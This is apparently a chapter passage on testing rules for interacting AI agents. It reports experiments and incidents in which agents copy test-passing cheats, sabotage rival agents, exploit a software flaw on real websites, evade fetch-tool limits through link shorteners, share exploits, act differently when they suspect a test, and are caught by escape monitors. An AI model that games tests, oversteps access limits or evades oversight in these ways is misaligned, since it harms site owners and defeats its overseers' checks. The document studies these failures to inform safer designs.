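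Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. Teammates with the same problem face the same temptation and might cheat without copying each other, so Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of cheats. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

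Luna's 44 per cent cheating rate with no cheat in view is probably due to the team instructions, which included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents that read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and did not read it. The rule for accepting work therefore weakened the rule against cheating even before any teammate had cheated.

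Vaid then tried several remedies on Luna agents that could see a teammate's cheat:

| Remedy | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Note from an honest agent in the record, cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |
| Line in the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat | 96% | 68% |
| One warning in the team chat, cheat not labelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat not labelled | 76% | 2.5% |

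To work, a warning had to come before the system accepted the cheat. After the same chat warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20 per cent when it had no label.

When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. That is far below 94 per cent but well above the 7 per cent for agents working alone, so rejection gives partial protection. Other agents can still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

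Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new problems. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the old agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. A host could therefore limit the effect by replacing agents that have seen a cheat accepted.

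### One agent per user

On a platform, agents serve different users, so there may be no manager to divide the work. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could exchange messages:

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
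|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing code | Value of released code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the clinic, which resembles the booking platform in earlier examples, many agents did not move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead. Three written instructions told agents to accept nothing less than a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. These instructions raised the success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, which was higher than the single agent's rate.

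In another setting, assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it.

A regimented rule helped here. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of them. Rerunning the cases unchanged fixed 46 per cent, and giving one lead agent the sole right to place orders fixed 47 per cent. With the shared computing budget, by contrast, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when they had a lead told to rank jobs by value. A lead is useful when nobody is setting priorities, but doesn't help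 when the agent that acts hasn't read its messages.

### Actions the test left out

A rule that works in a test may still fail in use. Agents may adapt to the rule (the Lucas critique) or do something the analyst did not include in the model.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide.

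An analyst who treated the fetching tool's limits as a regimented rule would have missed the workaround, as with the unauthorised channel that OpenAI's agents found.

Groups of agents can also do things that their members could not do alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, agents used exploits that others had shared on a message board. An analyst who lists possible actions by testing agents one at a time will miss actions that depend on the group.

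Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its October findings, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This makes testing safer, but also less likely to reveal how agents get around restrictions on real sites. Copies of websites can only partly replace the live web, because their builders must anticipate which flaws matter.

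### New agents and updated models

A rule may also fail because the population changes. To see how far one bad newcomer could spread its behaviour, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. The others saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. The planted agent did not cause all of the cheating, since some agents cheated before any neighbour had. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a host that tested only that problem would have concluded that the newcomer was harmless.

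A newcomer may also lie. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. An information rule that relies on honest reports may therefore work with one model and fail with another.

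Model updates can change the result even if the users stay the same. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon began to sabotage each other, for instance by disabling accounts and killing competing processes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

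Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, so a host that looked only at the final outcomes might miss this and decide that Mythos 5 agents need no rule against it. Newer models are also not always safer in groups, as the 59-point gap for Mythos Preview on the sepsis task shows. In the market experiments, too, the best trading rule depended on the model.

### Larger groups

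Rules that work for a few agents can fail for many. Lee and colleagues give the example of a turn-taking protocol that breaks down when agents flood the channel to get in first. Something similar happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents, which had no other way to coordinate, wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,000.

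Agents in large groups can also do too little. In the shared computing setting, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so team size may not explain the whole decline.

Making a team larger does not always lead to much more cheating. When the record was empty, 0 of 155 agents cheated in Vaid's teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. A host therefore has to test each rule at several team sizes instead of assuming that larger teams behave worse.

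### Agents that think they are in a test

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. The news service Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this effect prevented the company from finding important problems.

The size of the error depends on how often agents recognise the test:

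measured violation rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose an agent recognises the test in 80 per cent of runs and breaks the rules in 1 per cent of those, but breaks them in 10 per cent of the runs it thinks are real. The test then measures a violation rate of 2.8 per cent. The rate in use would be 10 per cent if agents there always think the situation is real. More test runs would make the 2.8 per cent more precise but would not bring it closer to 10. The error can also change which rule set looks best, because if agents behave well in the test anyway, monitoring and fines will seem to add only cost.

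An agent can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that in one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. An agent that suspects a test may follow rules more carefully because it expects scrutiny, or less carefully because it thinks nobody can get hurt. A host therefore can't just assume that test results are too optimistic and add a safety margin.

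### Releasing, retesting and revising

A host can release a rule set in stages, starting with few agents and actions that it can undo. If each run has a probability *p* of causing a certain kind of harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, so common harms usually appear within a few runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such actions in 20 runs is less than 1 per cent. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the host would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

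A small pilot also can't reveal problems that arise only among many agents, so the host should add agents in stages and be able to return to the previous stage.

The host should repeat its tests after each model change. It may not know when users switch models, but it can require every agent to declare its model and version on entry. Full tests are expensive, though. One pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios with Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. The host could run a short set of scenarios after minor updates and save the full set for new models.

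Some failures will get past any test, so the host also needs monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Searching the records afterwards is less reliable. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents above, but the fourth was in a set the search had missed. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts.

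The host should correct violations quickly because other agents may copy them first. In Vaid's experiment, 68 per cent of agents still copied a cheat after an audit had reversed the decision to accept it. If the host revises a rule in response, it should test the whole rule set again.

Before release, the host can compare rule sets across many populations, with different models, goals, group sizes and shares of dishonest agents. It should look at the worst result for each rule set as well as the average. Of the five trading rules tested earlier, the call market did best on both. Running many copies of one model does not make a population varied, because the copies can make the same choices. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

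### Who asks for such tests

Several researchers want tests of interacting agents to become routine. Lee and colleagues propose test societies with adjustable rules, autonomy and size. Vaid argues that developers should evaluate leading models in settings where they can see other agents' graded work. Anthropic would prefer to learn what makes these interactions succeed before agents interact on a large scale. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through scenarios for electricity grids and social welfare. This kind of what-if analysis takes fewer resources than testing and can suggest what to test, but it doesn't measure how likely a failure is.

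The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) from the research organisation Gradient Institute. The report lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to act.

These proposals do not bind anyone. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but that duty does not extend to platforms that host other people's agents. IANS reports that Anthropic's disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems, which concerns security more than rules for how agents interact. Anthropic's new controls apply to its models and evaluations, not to the platforms where those models interact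 with other agents.

Who could require such tests depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can order the tests. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, they could make testing a condition of entry. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents, so governments or the operators of the infrastructure that agents use would have to require the tests.
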